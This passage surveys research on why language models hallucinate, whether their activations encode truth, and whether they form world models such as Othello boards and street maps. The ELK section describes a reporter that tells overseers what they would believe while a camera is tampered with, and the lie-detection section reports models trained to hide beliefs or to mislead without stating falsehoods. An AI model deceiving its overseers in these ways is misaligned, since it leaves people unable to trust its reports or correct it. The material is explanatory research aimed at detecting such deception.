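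Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models from two families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data and scored the models on results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. A higher share consistently led to more discoveries, though the relationship weakened when repeated training made calibration worse. So spreading probability over unseen statements is useful when those statements have a learnable structure, particularly if someone can check the proposals.

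Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. Suppose at most K statements are true, and U statements are unseen and equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement then has at most a K/U chance of being true, however the model chooses among them. The expected error rate is therefore at least the innovation rate times 1 − K/U. Within this framework, a model can avoid errors entirely only by never producing a statement outside its training data.

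Das and Srivastava also trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews. These models predict each word from the previous one to six words. Human and AI judges decided whether each generated text could be a review, and the share of texts they rejected closely tracked the share that was new. The experiment is only weak evidence about factual errors in modern language models, because the judges assessed whether the texts were plausible, not whether they were true, and models this simple often write nonsense.

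### Experiments with controlled facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship more directly by controlling how often each fact appeared. They used 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, to train models that predict each item from the previous one. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 percent.

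The 50 percent figure does not contradict the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns use the bound as a guide to the direction of the effects and do not test it as an exact inequality.

They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, the models made fewer errors when fewer facts appeared only once. They also deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating some examples. For the smallest T5 model, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40 percent. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same but would have kept improving under ordinary training.

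This result supports a tradeoff between matching the data and avoiding errors, but only some kinds of miscalibration reduce errors. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current language models, the same change near the end of training increased false statements, while repeating examples at the start reduced them by 8 to 10 percent. Repetition can also make a model state the repeated facts too often, which would lower its error rate without teaching it more. Miao and Kearns warn about this bias and note that their results may not carry over from structured biographies to other kinds of facts.

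### Matching the data and knowing when to abstain

Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model which avoids hallucination should be poorly calibrated. By "calibrated" they mean that the model's outputs match the distribution of its training text, and δ measures the mismatch. A model that is poorly calibrated in this sense can still have confidence that reflects its accuracy. For example, a model that answers only when it is at least 90 percent sure, and otherwise says "I don't know", may have a large δ because that phrase is rare in the training text. Its answers can still be right as often as its confidence implies.

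The theorem concerns models that minimize cross-entropy on text and then generate samples from the resulting distribution. Other language models need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

A base model's probabilities can also show that it is guessing. If it spreads its probability over 365 birthdays, repeated samples will rarely agree, and its semantic confidence will be low. The false statement appears only when someone samples one date and treats it as an answer. Kalai and colleagues saw such disagreement even in a post-trained model. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

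In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues used this kind of disagreement to reduce errors in four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered every question in SimpleQA twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they weren't, it abstained. The published scores imply these rates:

| Model | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check | Correct, one answer | Correct, with check |
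|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

The check removed between a third and about two thirds of the wrong answers. It also removed some correct ones, which lowers a model's score on tests that give no credit for abstaining. These figures show that many factual errors in deployed models are unstable guesses. They do not measure the error rate that pretraining alone would produce, because the models had all gone through post-training.

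### Misconceptions copied from people

Disagreement between samples is much less useful when the training text is wrong. Suppose 70 percent of writers answering a question repeat a popular misconception and 30 percent give the correct answer. A perfect predictor gives the misconception a probability of 70 percent. A model that gave the correct answer 90 percent would have a loss 1.03 nats higher on that question. More text with the same mixture of answers would only make the model reproduce the error more precisely, because the error does not come from missing data, as a wrong guess about an unseen birthday does.

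If 70 percent of writers give the same false answer to a question, a calibrated base model assigns that answer a probability of about 70 percent, even though it is never true. The argument for semantic calibration is about the answers in the training distribution, so it supports calibration against the truth only where most of the relevant text is correct.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for such errors with 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover subjects including health, law, finance and politics. The best model tested answered 58 percent of them truthfully, compared with 94 percent for humans. Among the models tested, which included GPT-2 and GPT-3, the largest were generally the least truthful, although larger models usually do better on other language tasks.

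Lin and colleagues point out that this result is expected if models learn false answers from their training text, since a larger model can imitate that text more accurately. The questions target misconceptions, so the 58 percent figure is weak evidence about truthfulness on ordinary questions. The models are far weaker than current ones, but the reason for their errors does not depend on that.

Lin and colleagues therefore thought fine-tuning with objectives other than imitation was more promising than scaling alone. Later studies partly support this view. Kalai and colleagues cite several in which post-training made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions or endorse conspiracy theories. Consistency checks can't replace that training, because a model that has learned a widespread misconception may repeat it in every sample, even if its internal activations distinguish the false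 statement from a true one.

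## Internal features that track truth

Saying true things, representing which statements are true, and using that representation are separate properties. For example, a model that predicts text well will continue a flat-earth pamphlet by writing that the earth is flat. It may use a representation of truth to do this, because detecting that the pamphlet's earlier claims are false helps it predict that more false claims will probably follow.

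So even where cross-entropy favors false output, it may also favor an internal feature that tracks truth, if that feature helps predict the text.

### Probes and truth directions

For every token, each layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. We can treat this list as a vector h in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe computes

σ(θ · h + b),

where θ is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. To look for truth, researchers collect the activations for statements they know to be true or false, choose θ and b to tell them apart, and test the probe on new statements. If true and false statements separate along θ, it is a truth direction.

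A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read, but the rest of the network may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations along θ and checking whether the output changes. A probe can also succeed by detecting another feature that coincides with truth on the test statements.

### Why prediction might favor a truth feature

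The main argument for expecting such a feature is that some sources are more reliable than others, and a source that is wrong about one subject is more likely to be wrong about the next. If a passage calls the moon landing a hoax, a model can lower its loss by raising the probability that the passage will also call the earth flat. This argument has the form of the cheap-change test, since a model that ignored reliability could improve its predictions by tracking it.

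Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group reliable sources into a truthful "persona" with a shared style and beliefs. They tested this with Alpaca, a fine-tuned model, on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. A probe of the model's activations on the question alone could partly predict whether its answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 65 percent.

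They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions, which raised its share of truthful answers to the rest from 39 to 74 percent. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10 percent. The questions had no facts in common, so the model had apparently learned which kind of source to imitate. It may also have learned to answer "no", which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the share only from 54 to 59 percent, which is within the margin of error.

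In a more controlled experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on equations from invented sources. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and one, chosen at random, counted as true. In one dataset, two sources nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each source was truthful about different operators. Probes trained on half the operators worked better on the other half when the sources formed two consistent groups.

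In a related test, the model's activations contained both the true and the false answer to an equation, whichever source the equation came from. Probes recovered the true answer at least 91 percent of the time and the false one at least 79 percent of the time, compared with less than 50 percent for an unrelated answer. The model seems to have computed both answers and then picked the one that suited the source.

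This experiment also shows a limit of the argument. The true meanings were chosen at random, and the two groups of sources were equally consistent. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave the structure of the training data unchanged, so the model could learn only that there were two groups. Training can favor truth in particular only if true and false statements differ in structure, for example because false statements vary more.

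### A toy model of how the feature forms

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built such a difference into a toy model. Each training example has four tokens: a subject x, its attribute y, a second subject x′ and its attribute y′. One example might be "France Paris Churchill British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

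A model that has memorized the facts can check whether y belongs to x, and so whether to expect the correct y′. Let A be the number of possible attributes. If the model makes this check, its loss on y′ is zero in true examples and ln A in false ones, or (1 − ρ) ln A on average. Without the check, it must always give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ. For large A, this adds

H₂(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

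to the loss. The saving from the check is 0.69 nats when half of the examples are true and 0.056 nats when 99 percent are.

In the simplest version, a one-layer transformer performs the check by cancellation. The subject adds a vector for its correct attribute and subtracts one for itself. The attribute adds a vector for the subject it belongs to and subtracts one for itself. If all four vectors have length 1, they sum to zero for a matching pair and to a vector of length 2 for a mismatched one. The network then rescales its total activation to a fixed length. The total is smaller after a match, so rescaling makes the other components larger. These include the prediction of y′, which makes the model more confident, and a component that marks the token's position, which a linear probe can read. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the rescaling, no linear probe can separate true from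 false examples at the first attribute in this model.

They also trained a version in which every weight could change, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. It memorized the facts within 1,000 batches and then predicted the correct y′ with near certainty, even after a false statement. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or a million examples. Around the same time, the model became less confident in the correct y′ after false statements, which lowered its loss.

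The direction took longer to appear when false examples were rarer, but it still appeared when they made up one example in a thousand. With no false examples, it didn't appear in this version, where training could adjust the attention. It did appear in the simplest version, where the network had to attend equally to every token, so the architecture can produce a truth direction that the loss doesn't reward.

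Some evidence about the strength of this incentive in real text comes from Ravfogel and colleagues, who examined 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled the events. Among events labeled with certainty, about 2.1 percent were "certain-false". If one event in an article had this label, the chance that another did was about 4.3 percent. These figures imply that knowing one event's label reduces the uncertainty about another's by only about 0.0002 nats on average. The labels are also a poor measure of false statements, because they record whether an event happened. For example, "The ceasefire did not hold" mentions an event that did not happen, but the sentence may be true. The incentive is probably larger on the open web, where entire sites are unreliable, but these data don't measure it there.

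Tests on full-sized models are consistent with the hypothesis but don't establish the mechanism. Llama 3 8B assigned about 4.6 times less probability to the correct answer when a question followed two false statements instead of two true ones. A probe on the model's middle and late layers separated true from false statements with over 95 percent accuracy. Shifting the activations toward "true" tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false statements.

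Checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open base model, show the feature forming during pretraining. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true context above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows how much more uncertain the model's predictions were after false statements.

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC | Added uncertainty (entropy) |
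|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The truth direction developed gradually here, alongside memorization, and rescaling didn't seem to create it. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one of several ways such a direction could form.

### Searching without labels

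The first well-known attempt to find a truth direction used no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features share, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and records the activations when "Yes" follows it and when "No" does. It subtracts the average for each word, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is present. It then trains the probe to output probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ for the two versions that minimize

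(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (min(p⁺, p⁻))².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe in whichever orientation was more accurate.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets. Leaving out one model that had trained on most of the test datasets, average accuracy was 71.2 percent for CCS, 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. For GPT-J, the model most similar in design to current language models, accuracy was 61.7 percent for CCS, 56.0 percent for the model's own answers, and 78.1 percent for the probe trained with labels.

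Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. CCS remained 83.8 percent accurate on that model. This was early evidence that activations can contain a correct answer when the output is wrong.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the logical structure isn't unique to truth. Any yes-or-no feature of the questions has it too, such as whether a question contains the letter k. If p⁺ is 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the others, and p⁻ is 1 − p⁺, both terms of the loss are exactly zero.

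This proof shows only that such probes exist, but experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that training can find them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film-review prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Many CCS probes learned to detect the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The probes may have learned something simpler than her opinion, such as whether her answer matched the proposed one.

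Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so these failures don't show that the correct answers were missing from the activations. CCS found whatever feature was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns's suggestion that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. They argue that predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and that each set of beliefs can be as logically consistent as the truth.

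### Negation, new topics and causal tests

With labels, researchers can at least choose statements for which truth and its obvious substitutes differ. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that earlier probes, whether trained with or without labels, failed to generalize in basic ways. The probes trained with labels came from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, whose data contained no negations. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), these probes did not generalize to negated sentences, even after some training on other negated sentences.

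Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest in *The Geometry of Truth* that a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" may learn to detect that Paris and France are closely associated. Such a probe fails when the word "not" is added, because this reverses the truth of the statement but leaves the association in place. They therefore trained probes on statements together with their opposites, using three LLaMA-2 models. For the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were over 95 percent accurate at judging whether a Spanish word had a given English meaning.

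Their data also show that the probes detect more than how probable a text is. For negated statements about cities, truth correlated at −0.63 with the probability the largest model assigned, because "France" is a likely word after "Paris is not in" even though it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind.

To test whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark shifted its activations along θ while it labeled Spanish translations as true or false. In the results below for the 13-billion-parameter model, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse.

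| How they found the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting direction was about as accurate as the one from logistic regression but had a much larger effect on the output. The model's true-or-false judgments therefore depend on something close to this direction. The result is harder to interpret because the direction in the last row, which often fails to classify truth, also had a large effect, possibly because truth and probability almost coincide for these translations.

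Later studies disagree about how much of a problem negation remains. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that generalization to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the layer matters too. Probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, they had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements. This fits the explanation from association if the network computes association first and something closer to truth later.

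Transfer to new tasks is also uneven. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports widespread failures and concludes that models don't have one universal truth direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reaches a more moderate conclusion from tests on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but probes failed to transfer between these types and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Post-training may have contributed to that failure. Probes trained on one unusual form of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, well below chance.

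However, a single probe trained on all of these datasets did well on every one. A probe's failure to transfer therefore doesn't show that there is no general direction, because training on one task can't distinguish the general direction from others that also work for that task. But the combined probe's success is weaker evidence for a general direction than transfer would be, since the probe was trained on examples of every task.

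Many statements are neither true nor false, and a probe that can output only "true" or "false" cannot classify them correctly. In tests on 16 models, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such probes often classified these statements as true or false with high confidence. Probes with a third category did considerably better.

### When the experts are wrong

All these tests use statements on which well-informed people agree. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't distinguish truth from common belief. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text by what most experts in a field accept, and in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that occurs most often with its subject. Testing a feature on a question that experts get wrong would show whether it tracks truth or accepted belief.

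In 1980, most doctors thought that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later showed that a bacterium causes many of them. If a base model were trained only on text from before 1980, medical textbooks containing the mistaken claim would be among its most reliable sources. If the model marked the claim as false, it would assign more probability to errors in the rest of the textbook and less to the true statements that follow, which would raise its loss. So if the source-reliability argument is right, the feature would place the mistaken claim with the true ones.

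The model might still represent something about the real cause of ulcers. Suppose the corpus includes records of patients whose ulcers healed after they took antibiotics for another illness. A model could predict these records better by connecting the bacteria with the ulcers, but doing so doesn't require it to mark the textbook's claim as false. If the corpus contains no such evidence, the model has no correct answer for a probe to find.

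Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to get at such information when the model has it. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. But someone could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would look the same. The predictor may have had to work out what really happened in order to forecast the picture, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

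To answer such questions, they consider training a second component, the reporter, on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two reporters would do equally well in training:

- The direct translator reads the predictor's internal picture of events and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only where people would be fooled, and those are the cases that matter. They give identical answers in training, so their losses are identical and give no reason to expect one over the other. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

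The same thing would happen to a truth probe for the 1980 model. Suppose doctors label 1,000 medical statements and get 20 of them wrong. A probe that tracks medical opinion would match all 1,000 labels, while one that tracks the truth would match only 980. Removing the 20 wrong labels would make the two probes score equally well, but nobody in 1980 knew which labels those were, and collecting more from the same doctors wouldn't help.

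Extra conditions on the reporter have not solved the problem in general. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. The human simulator could satisfy this condition by using that state as a source of random numbers. It would use them to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, given the video, and answer as if that situation were real.

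Training a model to answer falsely in certain contexts can create a similar ambiguity on a small scale. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that did this. Where the model answers truthfully, the correct answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained there could be detecting either. When the researchers applied these probes to contexts where the model answered falsely, those in the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes gave the model's false answer. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the correct answers and trained the model to depart from them. The experiment therefore doesn't test the case where the model's sources, its trainers and the people labeling the data all share an error.

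Probes are not yet dependable even for detecting lies, meaning statements that contradict the model's own beliefs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 31 open models that had been prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. He then tested them on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which he verified from the models' written reasoning. The two detectors that read activations and the one that used output probabilities were much less accurate on these models. The fourth, which read the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 82 percent, partly because he had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, adds that some models can reliably mislead people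 without saying anything false, which a probe for false statements isn't designed to catch.

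## World models: what prediction forces a network to represent

In the diamond example, the predictor may have had to work out what happened in the room to predict what the camera would show. Some researchers expect the same of language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it.

That reality might be a chess position, a street map or the motion of a planet. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for anything from models of how a system changes to learned simulators. Here it means an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever produces the data. In a chess transcript, the state is the position of the pieces, and the rules determine how each move changes it.

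Someone who says that a network has a world model may be making any of three claims:

- **Presence:** the network's activations contain enough information to work out the state.
- **Readability:** a simple probe, such as a linear one, can recover the state from the activations.
- **Use:** the network's predictions depend on this representation, so editing it changes them in the right way.

Being able to decode the board from a transformer's activations is weak evidence that the transformer computes the board. The network receives the whole list of moves, and a short program can compute the board from that list. A powerful enough probe could therefore recover the board from a network that had not computed any of it.

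### Why a perfect predictor must track the state

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of a process with hidden states. The process prints a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin toss (0 or 1), and repeats these three steps forever. An observer who starts watching at a random moment doesn't know which step comes next.

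After 01, the next step must be the coin toss. After 10, it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Either way, the next digit has a 50 percent chance of being 0. But if it is 0, the following digit is certain to be 0 after 010 and 1 after 100. A predictor whose memory was the same after 01 and 10 could only give each value of that following digit a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats.

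The same argument works in general. The probability of a continuation is the product of its next-token probabilities, so if two histories give a continuation different probabilities, they must give at least one of its tokens different probabilities. A network whose memory is the same after both histories would make the same prediction at that token, and the prediction would be wrong for at least one of them. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so this error raises the expected loss whenever both histories can occur.

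A perfect predictor must therefore distinguish all histories that have different futures. The belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the observations, contains everything it needs. If b(s) is the current probability of state s, then after the token x the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) · P(x, s′ | s) / P(x),

where the sum runs over all states s, and P(x) is the probability that the observer gave to x before seeing it.

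The argument applies only to states that affect the data. Infinitely many hidden mechanisms can produce the same sequences with the same probabilities, and the prediction loss does not favor representing one over another.

It also assumes that the predictor has a memory that it updates after each token, as a recurrent network does. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens instead. It could predict the digit after 01 without distinguishing 01 from 10, then reread the sequence one step later to tell them apart. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

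### What the argument leaves open

Minimizing the loss does not guarantee a readable representation. Shai and colleagues describe a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It predicts one of their test processes perfectly, so no network can have a lower loss, but its activations do not represent the belief states linearly.

The argument also doesn't show that a network uses any particular representation. A perfect predictor must use something equivalent to the belief state, but a probe may find a copy that doesn't affect the output.

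A perfect predictor also doesn't have to represent two histories the same way when they have the same future. Two chess games that reach the same position by different moves need the same predictions, but a network can represent them differently without increasing its loss.

The argument is also much weaker for imperfect predictors. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove that a model which allows exactly the legal next tokens after every possible history also allows exactly the legal sequences. But a model can be almost perfect by this standard without representing the state at all. Their example is a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet it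 can make an illegal move only when a column is full, which is the case in fewer than 1 percent of possible positions. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the model's probabilities are also exactly right until the first column fills up late in the game, so its average loss is close to the minimum.

Two Connect-4 positions can have the same legal moves for hundreds of turns before a difference appears, so testing a model one move at a time will rarely detect that it has confused them.

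### A board inside a network trained on moves

The best-known evidence for a world model comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network saw only the names of squares, such as "E3", and had no information about the board or the rules.

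Othello-GPT's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this result. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of them from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to recover whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares, but a small neural network used as a probe was wrong on only 1.7 percent. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26 percent on an untrained network, so training had made the board much easier to recover.

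To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, the researchers edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different color. If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's N most probable moves. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Even on boards that no legal game could produce, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. These boards can't have appeared in training, so the predictions must depend on a representation whose parts the network can combine in new ways.

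Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that it only seemed nonlinear because of the choice of labels. The network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so each disc's label swaps every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6 percent accurate, while those for black, white and empty reached only 75 percent. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. So when a linear probe fails, the representation may still be linear under other labels.

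The board doesn't explain all of the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves in a layer where the full board wasn't yet readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Editing the board still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use the board alongside these simpler rules.

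### Belief states, from small processes to language models

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly. Shai and colleagues tested processes where even a perfect observer is often uncertain about the hidden state. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. If you plot every belief state an observer can reach as a point in a triangle, with one corner for each hidden state, the points form a fractal. A linear regression from the 64-dimensional activations of a small transformer to the belief states reproduced this pattern. When Shai and colleagues randomly reassigned the belief states among the inputs, the pattern disappeared, so the regression had not created it.

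In Mess3, however, anyone who knows the correct next-token probabilities can work out the belief state. A network could therefore show the fractal without representing anything beyond its next prediction. A second process separates the two. It prints two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about it, many of which imply the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). (An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.)

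For this process, no single layer contained the full set of belief states, so Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations from all the layers. This makes sense for a transformer, because the last layer needs only the information that helps predict the next token. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a similar division in transformers trained on constrained random walks, where one stage of the computation summarizes the history and another turns the summary into a prediction.

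Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on each process but did not test whether the networks used the representations. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models use such representations. Their processes were also simple, with only two or three different tokens. They gave six open models of up to 9 billion parameters sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. They designed 30 of the processes themselves, so the models are unlikely to have seen those in training. A model had to infer the rules from the sequence and also track the hidden state.

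Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. Replacing the part of the activations that the probes read with the representation of the correct belief state left the predictions about as good as before. Inserting an unrelated belief state made them much worse.

For a typical process, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a predictor that knows the process but sees only about the last four letters. In most cases, a probe could extract better predictions from the activations than the model itself produced. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could learn to predict well, so the results do not show how often this happens with arbitrary data.

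*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language, training a model on readable documents whose content depends on a planted hidden variable. The model's activations contained a noisier version of the belief state an ideal observer would have.

For the real world, the best-known example is a 2023 study of space and time by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark. Linear probes on a language model's activations for place names recovered a rough map of the world, and similar probes recovered the dates of historical events. This is evidence that the information can be read from the activations, but it is weaker evidence than the Othello edits that the model uses it. Texts about neighboring places share many words, so a rough map could arise from those similarities even if the model never used it to work out a distance or a route.

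### A map of Manhattan that doesn't fit together

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network's map is consistent. They used records of taxi trips in Manhattan to generate routes between pairs of intersections, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained three transformers to predict the next direction. The first learned from shortest routes, the second from shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and the third from random walks through the streets.

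All three models passed the usual tests for having learned the map. Their most probable next turn was almost always legal, and linear probes recovered the current intersection with 91 to 99 percent accuracy.

Vafa and colleagues added two tests of consistency. The compression test compared two different routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination, and checked whether the network accepted the same continuations after both. A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability of at least 1 percent. The distinction test compared two routes ending in different states, using continuations that are legal after only one of them. It measured how often the network accepted these continuations after the right route and rejected them after the other. Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, to simulate detours,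 and checked whether it could still reach the destination.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The low distinction scores in the first two rows are partly due to the data. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, so it would reject many legal continuations. It should do well on compression, however, because two shortest routes that meet on the way to the same place continue in the same way. The compression scores are therefore stronger evidence of inconsistency, although the test is strict. A pair fails if even one turn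 has a probability just above 1 percent after one route and just below it after the other.

The reconstructed maps don't depend on this threshold. Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by thousands of routes from the random-walk network, adding false streets only when no real street could explain a turn. The map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They drew a second map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's errors, and this map was much closer to the real one.

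### How a good predictor can have a bad map

Part of the explanation is that the training data may not contain what the network needs to learn. A driver who always takes the shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn, so a network trained on such routes can have a low loss without being able to recover from one. Random walks cover many more situations, and the network trained on them handled detours much better.

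Othello shows the same effect. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the network trained on random games and to one that Li and colleagues had trained on about 112,000 championship games. The network trained on random games did well on the compression and distinction tests, and played almost perfectly after forced changes to its moves. The championship network did poorly on the tests and failed immediately after such changes. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain much less information about the rules.

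Averaging also hides errors. Manhattan has 4,580 intersections in this dataset. If traffic were spread evenly, a network that was always wrong at one of them would make mistakes on about 0.02 percent of turns. A network could have false streets at dozens of intersections and still choose a legal turn 99 percent of the time.

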